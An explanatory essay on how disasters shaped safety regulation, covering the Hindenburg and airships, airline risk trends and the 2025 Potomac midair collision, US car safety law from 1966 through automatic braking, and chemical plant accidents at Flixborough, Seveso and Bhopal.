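The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. Thirty-five of the 97 people on board died, as did a member of the ground crew. American and German investigators both thought that an electrical discharge had probably ignited leaking hydrogen, but could not prove it. Germany's other passenger airship, the Graf Zeppelin, was flying home from Brazil at the time. It landed two days later and never carried a paying passenger again.

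Judging only by the timing, the Hindenburg fire ended the airship service. The ship had carried about 1,000 passengers across the North Atlantic in 1936, and its next flight to Europe was fully booked. After the fire, the Zeppelin company kept building a sister ship, which first flew in September 1938.

The obvious remedy was helium, which does not burn. The United States produced nearly all of the world's supply and had restricted exports since the 1920s. In September 1937, after the fire, Congress relaxed the restrictions, partly so that Germany could buy helium for passenger airships. But Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and the Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to approve the sale because he feared that the helium would have military uses. So the United States responded to the fire by making a safer version possible, and a diplomatic decision kept airships on the ground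 in 1938.

Helium lifts less than hydrogen, so the company redesigned the sister ship for about 40 passengers instead of the Hindenburg's 72, leaving fewer fares to cover a large crew's wages. Helium airships were also vulnerable to storms. The US Navy's Akron went down in one in 1933, killing 73 people. Britain had already scrapped its remaining large airship after the R101 crashed in France in 1930 and killed 48.

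Aeroplanes were meanwhile catching up. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific in flying boats in 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939. Its Boeing 314 took about 24 hours in the air to reach Lisbon and cost $375 one way. The Hindenburg had taken two to three days and charged $450 in its last season. With helium, airships might have run for another year or two before the war and better aeroplanes ended their service. The fire determined when passenger airships stopped, but aeroplanes best explain why nobody brought them back.

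Aeroplanes and airships were both barely entrenched in the 1930s, so entrenchment cannot explain why aeroplanes got safety rules and airships disappeared. Aeroplanes had better prospects because thousands were flying and airlines could replace a bad model with a better one. Passenger airships came from one company with two ships, and losing one of them ended the business.

### Fewer deaths per boarding

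*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) measures the risk of flying as passenger deaths per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide. This is a better measure than deaths per mile because most crashes happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one.

| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
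| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. These figures do not show how much of the fall came from crash investigations, because engines, flight simulators and navigation also improved over the same years. Some improvements did begin with crashes. After an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, the FAA in 1974 required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

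### The 2025 collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), it was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

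As over the Grand Canyon, safety depended on pilots seeing each other. Homendy told Congress that the controller warned the helicopter crew about the jet two minutes before the collision. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear by eye, and the controller agreed. But because of poor reception, they had not heard the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was turning towards a different runway. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter's own microphone blocked those words. According to the FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026), even a helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at its permitted height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway.

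The FAA closed that stretch of the river to helicopters after the crash, except for missions such as medical emergencies and presidential transport. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to keep the route closed whenever jets were using the runway, and two days later the FAA deleted the section from its charts. In January 2026 it made the restriction permanent and barred routine training flights. The FAA's *New Measure to Enhance Safety between Airplanes & Helicopters* (2026) then ended reliance on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airplanes in busy airspace across the country, and required controllers to keep them apart by radar.

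The NTSB finished its inquiry in a year, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Its statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The most contested recommendation concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB calculated that a collision-avoidance system using it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The NTSB has recommended the equipment since 2008, but the FAA has never required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

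Congress has moved more slowly than the FAA. Its annual defence law, passed in December 2025, generally requires military aircraft to broadcast their position within 30 miles of Washington, but lets officials waive the requirement. The NTSB strongly opposed that exemption, FLYING reported. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which went further, the same month. The Pentagon withdrew its support just before the House voted in February 2026, and the bill failed by 264 votes to 133, one short of the two-thirds it needed. The House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10 in April.

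On 17 November, negotiators from the two chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the terms for the military (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*). These terms were still open in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. So 22 months after the collision, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law in response. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

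Prominent politicians appear to have proposed limiting airline flights only at Reagan National Airport. The FAA reduced hourly arrivals there, and three senior Democrats asked it to keep them low until the control tower was fully staffed, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Virginia's senators, Mark Warner and Tim Kaine, promised a bill to cut the number of flights. The bill was likely to face opposition from members of Congress whose states the flights serve, and similar efforts had largely failed, according to ARLnow's *Sens. Warner and Kaine promise bill to reduce flights at Reagan National* (2026). Before the collision, controllers had heard that cutting arrivals was "too political", according to an internal memo quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Congress had added flights to the airport in 2024.

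The strictest limits therefore applied to helicopter flights the city could do without. The Army had planned to resume training near the airport in December 2026, but postponed it after objections from lawmakers and the NTSB. AVweb reported that the Army now hoped to restart in January.

A technical failure that autumn showed how disruptive a wider stop would be. On 13 November 2026 new routers overloaded the network that links controllers with aircraft, and the FAA halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to AVweb's *Duffy to Testify Before Senate on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA disabled the routers and paused installation of new ones. According to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*, within days the Transportation Secretary was asking Congress for $50 billion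 to modernise air traffic control, and one Republican congressman backed him, arguing that the economy could not function without predictable air travel.

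## Cars, from 1965

About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1965, or 129 a day. That was one more than died in the Grand Canyon collision, which had helped lead to the creation of a new federal aviation agency. Road deaths had exceeded 20,000 every year since 1925, yet until 1966 no federal agency could set safety standards for cars sold to the public. Congress had done little more than regulate brake fluid and seat belts and, in 1964, order standards for the cars the government bought.

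### Why the deaths produced no law

Most fatal crashes killed one or two people. Local newspapers reported them, and the police looked for a driver to blame. Because road deaths were spread across the country, a few at a time, they never amounted to a focusing event, and officials saw the total only as an annual statistic.

Drivers were often to blame for crashes, through drink, speed or carelessness, but that did not explain why the people in them died. Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived an aircraft crash in 1917, began collecting evidence on that question at Cornell University in the 1940s. When a car hits a tree, the car stops but the driver keeps moving and hits the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. Safety researchers called this the "second collision", and its severity depends largely on the car's design. By the mid-1950s they knew that seat belts, padded dashboards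 and stronger door latches would save lives even if nobody drove any better. Ford advertised a package of such features in 1956. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell.

Meanwhile, daily life had come to depend on the car. In the 1960 census, nearly four households in five had one, and about two thirds of workers travelled to work by car. Any limit on cars would have restricted most voters. Even in 1923, when far fewer people drove, Cincinnati voters rejected a proposal to fit every car with a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour, after car dealers campaigned hard against it. Governments went on to regulate drivers and roads through licences, speed limits and better junctions.

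Dependence on cars explains why nobody tried to halt their use. It doesn't explain why design rules took so long, because requiring seat belts wouldn't have stopped anyone from driving. The scattered deaths, the habit of blaming drivers, and manufacturers' wish to avoid regulation are better explanations for that delay.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 Act

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on road safety in 1965. In July Senator Robert Kennedy pressed the heads of General Motors (GM) on how much the company spent on safety research. They said about $1.25 million a year, and Kennedy then got them to state its 1964 profit, which was $1.7 billion.

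That November Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer who had been advising Ribicoff's staff, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Its first chapter attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car whose back wheels could tuck under in a hard turn. Most of the rest argued that manufacturers knew about the second collision and had neglected it in favour of styling. Federal engineers tested the 1960–63 Corvair and reported in 1972 that it was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars of its time. Nader's best-known accusation was therefore his weakest, but the crash research supported his general argument.

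GM made Nader's book famous by hiring private detectives to investigate him. They told his friends and former teachers that they were checking his suitability for a job, and asked about his politics and sex life. The press found out in March 1966, and on 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing of Ribicoff's subcommittee. The Senate passed a car safety bill in June by 76 votes to none, and the House followed in August by 371 to none. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September.

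No disaster preceded this law. Cars were as indispensable in 1956 as in 1966, and crashes had been killing people for decades, so neither entrenchment nor the death toll explains why the law passed when it did. A scandal about a company's conduct gave reporters a story with a villain and a victim, which crashes had seldom provided.

The Act empowered the government to issue safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, so that a laboratory could test a car against it. The agency that writes them has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. The first standards, which applied to cars made from January 1968, required seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact and windscreens less likely to cut people. Unlike an aircraft maker, a car maker doesn't need government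 approval before it sells a new model. The company itself certifies that the model complies, and the government can test cars afterwards and impose penalties.

The standards applied only to new vehicles. Owners of the more than 90 million vehicles already on American roads could keep driving them until they wore out.

Defects in cars already sold came under a different part of the Act, which required a manufacturer to notify buyers by certified mail when it found a safety defect. The government could also identify a defect itself and order the notice. Manufacturers did not have to pay for repairs until October 1974, when Congress amended the Act to make them repair the car free of charge, replace it or refund its price. A recall resembles the FAA's airworthiness directive, except that federal law does not stop anyone from driving an unrepaired car. When airbag inflators made by the Japanese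 company Takata began to explode and throw metal fragments at drivers, carmakers had to recall about 67 million of the inflators in the United States, but NHTSA and the carmakers could only urge owners to stop driving the most dangerous cars.

### The ignition interlock

The 1974 law that gave drivers free repairs also got rid of the ignition interlock, a safety device they hated. New cars had belts, but few people wore them, so in 1969 the government proposed requiring "automatic restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. It had airbags in mind. Manufacturers objected, and in April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, who ran Ford, complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office. The White House then pressed the Department of Transportation to postpone the requirement. Ford preferred the interlock, which the department accepted as an alternative for cars made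 from August 1973.

The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had sat down and buckled their belts, in that order. A seat sensor detected weight, so a dog or a heavy bag of groceries could also stop the car from starting. The interlock sharply raised belt use. Observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found nearly six in ten drivers belted in cars with interlocks, compared with fewer than three in ten in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But many owners disconnected the device, and a great many wrote to Congress.

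Congress banned the seat-belt interlock requirement about fourteen months after it took effect. The amendment also limited any compulsory belt buzzer to eight seconds and let Congress veto future rules on automatic restraints. The interlock irritated drivers daily, while the people it saved could rarely know it had saved them. Collapsible steering columns, which drivers don't notice unless they crash, stayed mandatory without opposition.

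The eight-second limit lasted until 2012. NHTSA finalised a rule in early 2025 that required longer front-seat warnings from September 2026 and new rear-seat warnings from September 2027. Manufacturers asked for more time and flexibility, and the agency has since relaxed the requirements, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

### Twenty-eight years to compulsory airbags

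After the interlock, the dispute over automatic restraints continued through four more presidencies. GM offered airbags as an option on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. President Ford's Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, decided against a mandate in 1976. Brock Adams, his successor under President Carter, issued one in 1977 that would first apply to 1982 models.

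The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in October 1981. Manufacturers could satisfy it with either airbags or automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. In 1977 the government had expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might cost about $1 billion a year and save few lives.

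State Farm, a car insurer that would have to pay for the injuries, challenged the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags alone, but it had not considered doing so. All nine justices agreed on this point, and five also held that the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". But it sent the question back to the department for a better-reasoned decision, without ordering anyone to install airbags.

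In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Transportation Secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic restraints from the 1987 model year, unless states with two thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts by April 1989. Carmakers began paying for campaigns for state belt laws. New York passed the country's first that summer, and most states followed, but too few of their laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the mandate, so the country ended up with both belt laws and automatic restraints. Chrysler, by then run by Iacocca, made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars, and in 1991 Congress required front airbags in every new car from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

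The cost of these measures does not explain the delay. Viscusi and Gayer, two economists sceptical of safety regulation, compared rules in Regulation (2002), a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute. The 1967 steering-column standard and the 1984 belt and airbag rule were among the cheapest they listed, at about $100,000 per life saved in 1990 dollars. Some of the industry's warnings about airbags were right. Early models inflated hard enough to kill small adults and children in minor crashes, and NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to them between 1990 and 2008. Most of the dead were not wearing belts. NHTSA allowed weaker inflation from the 1998 models and later required systems that adjust to the person in the seat, after which such deaths became rare.

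### Deaths per mile

The usual measure of road danger is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, including deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. The 2025 death toll below comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, and the older figures come from the federal historical series.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
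| 1946 | 31,900 | 9.35 |
| 1956 | 38,000 | 6.05 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,500 | 3.25 |
| 1986 | 46,100 | 2.51 |
| 1996 | 42,100 | 1.69 |
| 2006 | 42,700 | 1.42 |
| 2016 | 37,800 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,600 | 1.10 |

The death rate per mile driven has fallen by 80 percent since 1966, but deaths have fallen by only 28 percent because Americans drive more than three times as far. In the first half of 2026, an estimated 16,750 people died, and the rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year.

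Like steamboats, cars had been getting safer before Congress regulated them, but the improvement had stalled. The death rate on the roads fell by only 9 percent in the decade before the 1966 Act, and it was rising in the last five years of that decade. It fell by 41 percent in the decade after the Act, though not all of that was due to the standards. Deaths dropped by almost 9,000 between 1973 and 1974, when petrol ran short and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel.

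NHTSA estimates how many lives changes to the vehicles themselves have saved. It compares the outcomes of real crashes in cars with and without a given device, then applies the result to each year's deaths. Lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45 percent. If 100 people died wearing belts, about 182 would have died in the same crashes without them, so the belts saved about 82. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used this method for 1960 to 2012 and reviewed 26 federal standards. NHTSA estimates that lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012, and that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56 percent lower risk of death for its occupants than the average vehicle in the late 1950s.

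NHTSA's latest estimate, in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, is larger. It credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. This overstates the government's effect, because manufacturers installed some of the equipment before the rules required it and would have installed more without them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the benefits, measured in dollars, to the federal requirements. It puts the total cost of the equipment, including extra fuel, at about $1 trillion in 2019 dollars. It puts the total benefits at $17.3 trillion including a value for lost life and health, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses such as wages and medical bills.

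About 36,000 people died on the roads in 2019. Adding the estimated 40,000 lives saved would raise the death rate to roughly 2.3, still far below the 5.5 of 1966. Safer roads, less drunk driving and quicker medical care presumably explain much of the remaining drop. The number of lives saved by belts also depends on how many people wear them, and current levels of belt use owe a good deal to the state laws that Dole's bargain encouraged.

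### Peltzman's objection

The federal method compares people who have already crashed, so it would miss any extra crashes that happened because drivers felt safer. The economist Sam Peltzman had raised this possibility in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers give up some safety to arrive sooner, and that a device that makes crashes less deadly reduces the danger of driving fast. He therefore expected them to drive faster or less attentively, with some of the added danger falling on pedestrians, whom belts and padding don't protect.

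Peltzman built a statistical model of road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He projected it to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new devices, but actual deaths were about what his model predicted. Fewer people died inside cars than projected, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal crashes. He concluded that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out almost all of the gain.

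Critics attacked the model. Leon Robertson (1977) objected that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with the pedestrians at a time when motorcycling was growing fast. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, found that plausible changes to Peltzman's equations reversed the result, so that the standards appeared to have saved thousands of lives. The period was also a poor test, because many cars on the road in 1972 predated the standards and most people did not wear the belts they had. Viscusi and Gayer note that supporters of belts had forecast a fall of 10 to 25 percent in the occupant death rate by 1972, which did not happen. Either Peltzman's theory or low belt use would explain this.

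Cohen and Einav (2003) used better data in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. States had adopted belt laws at different times, so they could compare changes in belt use with changes in deaths, including deaths of people outside the car. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people at greater risk. Belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. Peltzman was probably right that some drivers adjust, but the evidence since 1975 suggests that they don't adjust enough to cancel the benefit. Pedestrian deaths fell by about half between 1979 and 2009. They have risen a good deal since, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) linked the increase to the growing number of sport utility vehicles, which are heavy and tall.

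### Automatic braking in 2026

The current dispute concerns automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and then applies the brakes. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to make it nearly universal by 2022. All twenty had it on at least 95 percent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. But a voluntary promise sets no minimum for how well the brakes must work. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set one.

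NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024. It requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour without help from the driver, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). Manufacturers asked it to reconsider and won only minor changes. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new Trump administration decided what to do.

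On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* refers to an extension, but the change is still a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days. The agency said that tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speeds and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary.

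NHTSA routinely finishes rules late. By December 2024 it had finished only 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in its 2012, 2015 and 2021 transport laws, according to *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion column in the truckers' magazine Land Line. The columnist thought some of the delays were useful, because drivers of heavy trucks had reported automatic brakes engaging with nothing in the road.

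In its formal notice, which Land Line quoted, NHTSA gave a further reason for the car delay. Under the existing deadline, manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be "prohibited from sale". The head of the carmakers' association had also warned that companies might withdraw some models. A safety standard that most new cars cannot meet would in effect halt their sale, and the agency proposed the delay to prevent that. By its own estimate, the standard would save 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths, roughly as many as occur on American roads every week.

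## Chemical plants, from 1974

A chemical plant can store enough of a dangerous substance to kill thousands of people in one night, though most plants run for decades without killing anyone off site. Three accidents between 1974 and 1984, in England, Italy and India, led to most of the laws that now govern such plants. None of these laws banned the process or substance that had caused the accident.

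### Flixborough and Seveso

The Nypro works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. The first stage of the process blew air through liquid cyclohexane, a flammable solvent, in six linked reactors. Only about 6 percent of the liquid reacted on each pass, so the plant had to keep a large quantity circulating. The cyclohexane was at about 155°C, far above its normal boiling point of 81°C, and only pressure kept it liquid.

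In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, which they designed by drawing it full size in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the forces that pressure would exert on the bent pipe, and the works had no qualified mechanical engineer at the time. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped, turned to vapour and exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday.

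Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act two months later, but the bill had been introduced well before the explosion. The government responded to the explosion itself by appointing a committee of experts on major hazards. Regulations made in 1982 on its advice required firms to notify the authorities if they held more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Nypro rebuilt the plant with a different process and closed it in 1981 for commercial reasons.

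The second accident, on 10 July 1976, killed nobody at the time. A reactor at the ICMESA works near Milan overheated and released a toxic cloud over the town of Seveso. The works made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and weedkillers. Workers had stopped an unfinished batch for the weekend and left it hot and unstirred. The top layer slowly decomposed, giving off heat that sped up the decomposition until the pressure burst a safety disc. The cloud contained dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product. A common estimate is about a kilogram, though others differ widely. Almost 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities moved more than 700 people from their homes, but did not start until 16 days after the release, partly because the company had taken more than a week to tell them about the dioxin.

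The Seveso works never reopened. In 1982 the European Community adopted its first law on major industrial accidents, which became known as the Seveso Directive. It required firms holding large amounts of listed substances to explain to the authorities how an accident could happen and how they would prevent it. The authorities had to prepare emergency plans and make sure people living nearby knew what to do. The current version, adopted in 2012, covers about 12,000 sites.

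### The leak at Bhopal

The plant at Bhopal, in central India, made an insecticide called Sevin. The Indian government had invited foreign companies to invest, and it owned 22 percent of the American company Union Carbide's local subsidiary, which ran the plant, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. The city had zoned the site for light industry. At first the plant only mixed ingredients made elsewhere, including small amounts of imported methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very poisonous liquid. Competition then led the subsidiary to make its own ingredients. By 1984 the plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff, pay, training and maintenance, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*.

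MIC reacts with water and gives off heat. On the night of 2 December 1984, at least half a tonne of water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The heat and rust from the tank, which acted as a catalyst, sped up the reaction until the liquid boiled and the pressure forced open a relief valve. About 40 tons escaped over 90 minutes, and the vapour, which was heavier than air, spread along the ground through crowded settlements, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*. A model cited in the paper put concentrations in the worst-hit areas above 25 parts per million, compared with an American limit for workers of 0.02.

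How the water got in is still disputed. Plant workers blamed a routine cleaning job earlier that evening, when a worker flushed blocked pipes without first inserting a metal disc to seal them off from the rest of the system. On this account, the water ran back through leaking valves and a connecting pipe, added that year, into the tank. Indian government scientists reported in 1985 that water could have entered through these pipes. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, though nobody has stood trial for it. Ashok Kalelkar, a company consultant, argued in 1988 that a resentful employee had attached a hose directly to the tank, and that water from the cleaning job could not have travelled so far uphill through the pipes.

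Either way, the plant should have been able to survive the mistake or the crime, because it had several devices for that purpose:

- **Refrigeration.** A cooling unit was meant to keep the MIC near freezing, where it would have reacted slowly. Managers had shut it down that June.
- **Scrubber.** This tower neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby that night, and it was too small for a release on this scale.
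- **Flare.** A burning flame should have destroyed gas that got past the scrubber, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe.
- **Water sprays.** These could have absorbed some of the gas, but they did not reach the top of the vent stack, 33 metres up.

In September 1984 Union Carbide's own safety inspectors reported that water could set off a runaway reaction in the methyl isocyanate tanks at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. The company did not pass the report on to the Bhopal plant.

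### Counting the dead and paying for them

Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal differ by a factor of more than five, partly because they cover different periods. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800, close to the state government's count of immediate deaths, which Union Carbide also used. *Changes in Risk in Medium Business Plating and Paint Manufacturing Plants*, a study of Korean factories, gives 2,500 to 6,000. In 2010 India's government told the Supreme Court that 5,295 people had died, a figure based on successful compensation claims. Amnesty International's *Clouds of Injustice* (2004) estimates 7,000 to 10,000 deaths within three days and 15,000 more over the next two decades. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths later.

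The lower figures probably miss many victims, because families buried and cremated large numbers of people without any record, and a claimant had to prove that the gas had caused the death. The higher figures depend on attributing later deaths to the gas, which is hard without records of how much gas each person had inhaled. *A comparative assessment* notes that nobody measured exposure at the time. Many survivors then fled when engineers briefly restarted the plant to dispose of the remaining MIC, and never came back, which made later study harder.

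In 1985 the Indian government gave itself the sole right to sue on behalf of the Bhopal victims. It sued Union Carbide in New York, but in 1986 the judge ruled that the case belonged in India. The government then claimed more than $3 billion in an Indian court. In February 1989 it accepted $470 million in a settlement that the Supreme Court approved. The court had assumed about 3,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries, but Indian tribunals eventually made awards to more than half a million people. Most of the injured initially received 25,000 rupees, well under $1,000. The government asked for more money in 2010, and the Supreme Court refused in 2023.

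India also rewrote its laws. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 allowed the central government to close any factory or cut off its electricity and water, so officials could halt a dangerous site without banning the industry. A 1987 amendment to the Factories Act set up committees to vet the location of hazardous plants, required managers to tell workers and neighbours about the dangers, and gave workers a right to warn of imminent danger. The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 required companies handling hazardous substances to carry insurance and to compensate accident victims without proof of fault, though the fixed payment for a death was only 25,000 rupees. By 1994, large projects needed an environmental assessment before construction, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*.

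### Institute and the right to know

Institute was the obvious place for Americans to worry about a repeat, because Union Carbide's plant there made the same pesticide as the Bhopal plant from the same chemical, MIC. The company stopped making MIC at Institute after Bhopal, added safety equipment and started again in May 1985. On 11 August the plant leaked a cloud of other chemicals, mainly aldicarb oxime, which it used to make a different pesticide. Nobody died, but about 135 people, most of whom lived nearby, went to hospital.

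In October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Neighbours in both places had not known what the plants stored, and the Act dealt with that problem first. A plant must report the hazardous chemicals it holds and notify officials at once of a serious leak, and local committees must use the information to plan for emergencies. Larger factories must also publish their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals. The Act did not tell companies how to run their plants. National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the latest change, a June 2026 rule that aligns the hazard categories on the yearly inventory forms with those on workers' safety sheets.

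Disclosure was cheap for companies and hard to oppose in public. It also gave residents facts they could use against a particular plant, as people near Institute eventually did.

### What the safety rules oblige a plant to do

Congress regulated the plants themselves in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989. The amendments ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write accident-prevention rules to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules to protect the surrounding public. They also created the Chemical Safety Board. Like the NTSB in aviation, the board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue orders. The amendments also placed a "general duty" on owners to identify hazards and run a safe plant even where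 no specific rule applied.

OSHA's process safety management standard took effect in 1992. It applies to any process containing more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, only 250 pounds for MIC. The company must have a team analyze what could go wrong at each step of the process, and must repeat the analysis at least every five years. It must also write operating procedures, train workers, inspect and maintain equipment, investigate serious incidents and check its own compliance every three years. Before altering equipment, even temporarily, it must examine how the change affects safety. This requirement, called management of change, would have caught the temporary pipe at Flixborough. The maintenance rules are relevant to Bhopal, where safety devices were idle while the tank was full.

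EPA's rule followed in 1996. It borrowed OSHA's requirements for the most dangerous processes and added duties to protect people outside the plant. A plant must estimate how far its worst possible release could spread, list its accidents from the previous five years, coordinate with local emergency services, and send EPA a risk management plan. EPA sorts processes into three levels, with the lightest duties for those whose worst release would not reach a place like a school or hospital and that have had no accident with effects outside the plant in five years. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case estimates in 1999 after officials warned that terrorists could use them.

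Both rules leave the choice of chemicals and equipment to the company, and how well they work depends on the company's compliance and the regulator's inspections. The OSHA standard already covered BP's refinery at Texas City when an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005. Investigators found that BP had neglected maintenance and training for years and that OSHA had seldom done the thorough inspections that might have exposed this.

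Accidents have become rarer. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes weakening the rule, counts 147 reportable accidents at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 in 2023, or about 12 and 7 per 1,000 facilities. These figures cannot show whether the rules caused the decline, because companies were also replacing old equipment and the basic rules hardly changed over the decade.

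### Responsible Care

The industry's own programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, three years before the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on process safety, pollution, communication with neighbours and other subjects. At first nobody outside the companies checked whether they kept these promises, and the association did not expel members that fell short. Companies also worried about their reputation abroad. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes major chemical corporations declaring in the late 1980s that they had "no double standards", because reporters had found the plants at Bhopal and Institute so different.

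Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic release figures that the 1986 Act had made public. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Firms with worse records had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some cared more about the label than about reducing pollution. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased pollution.

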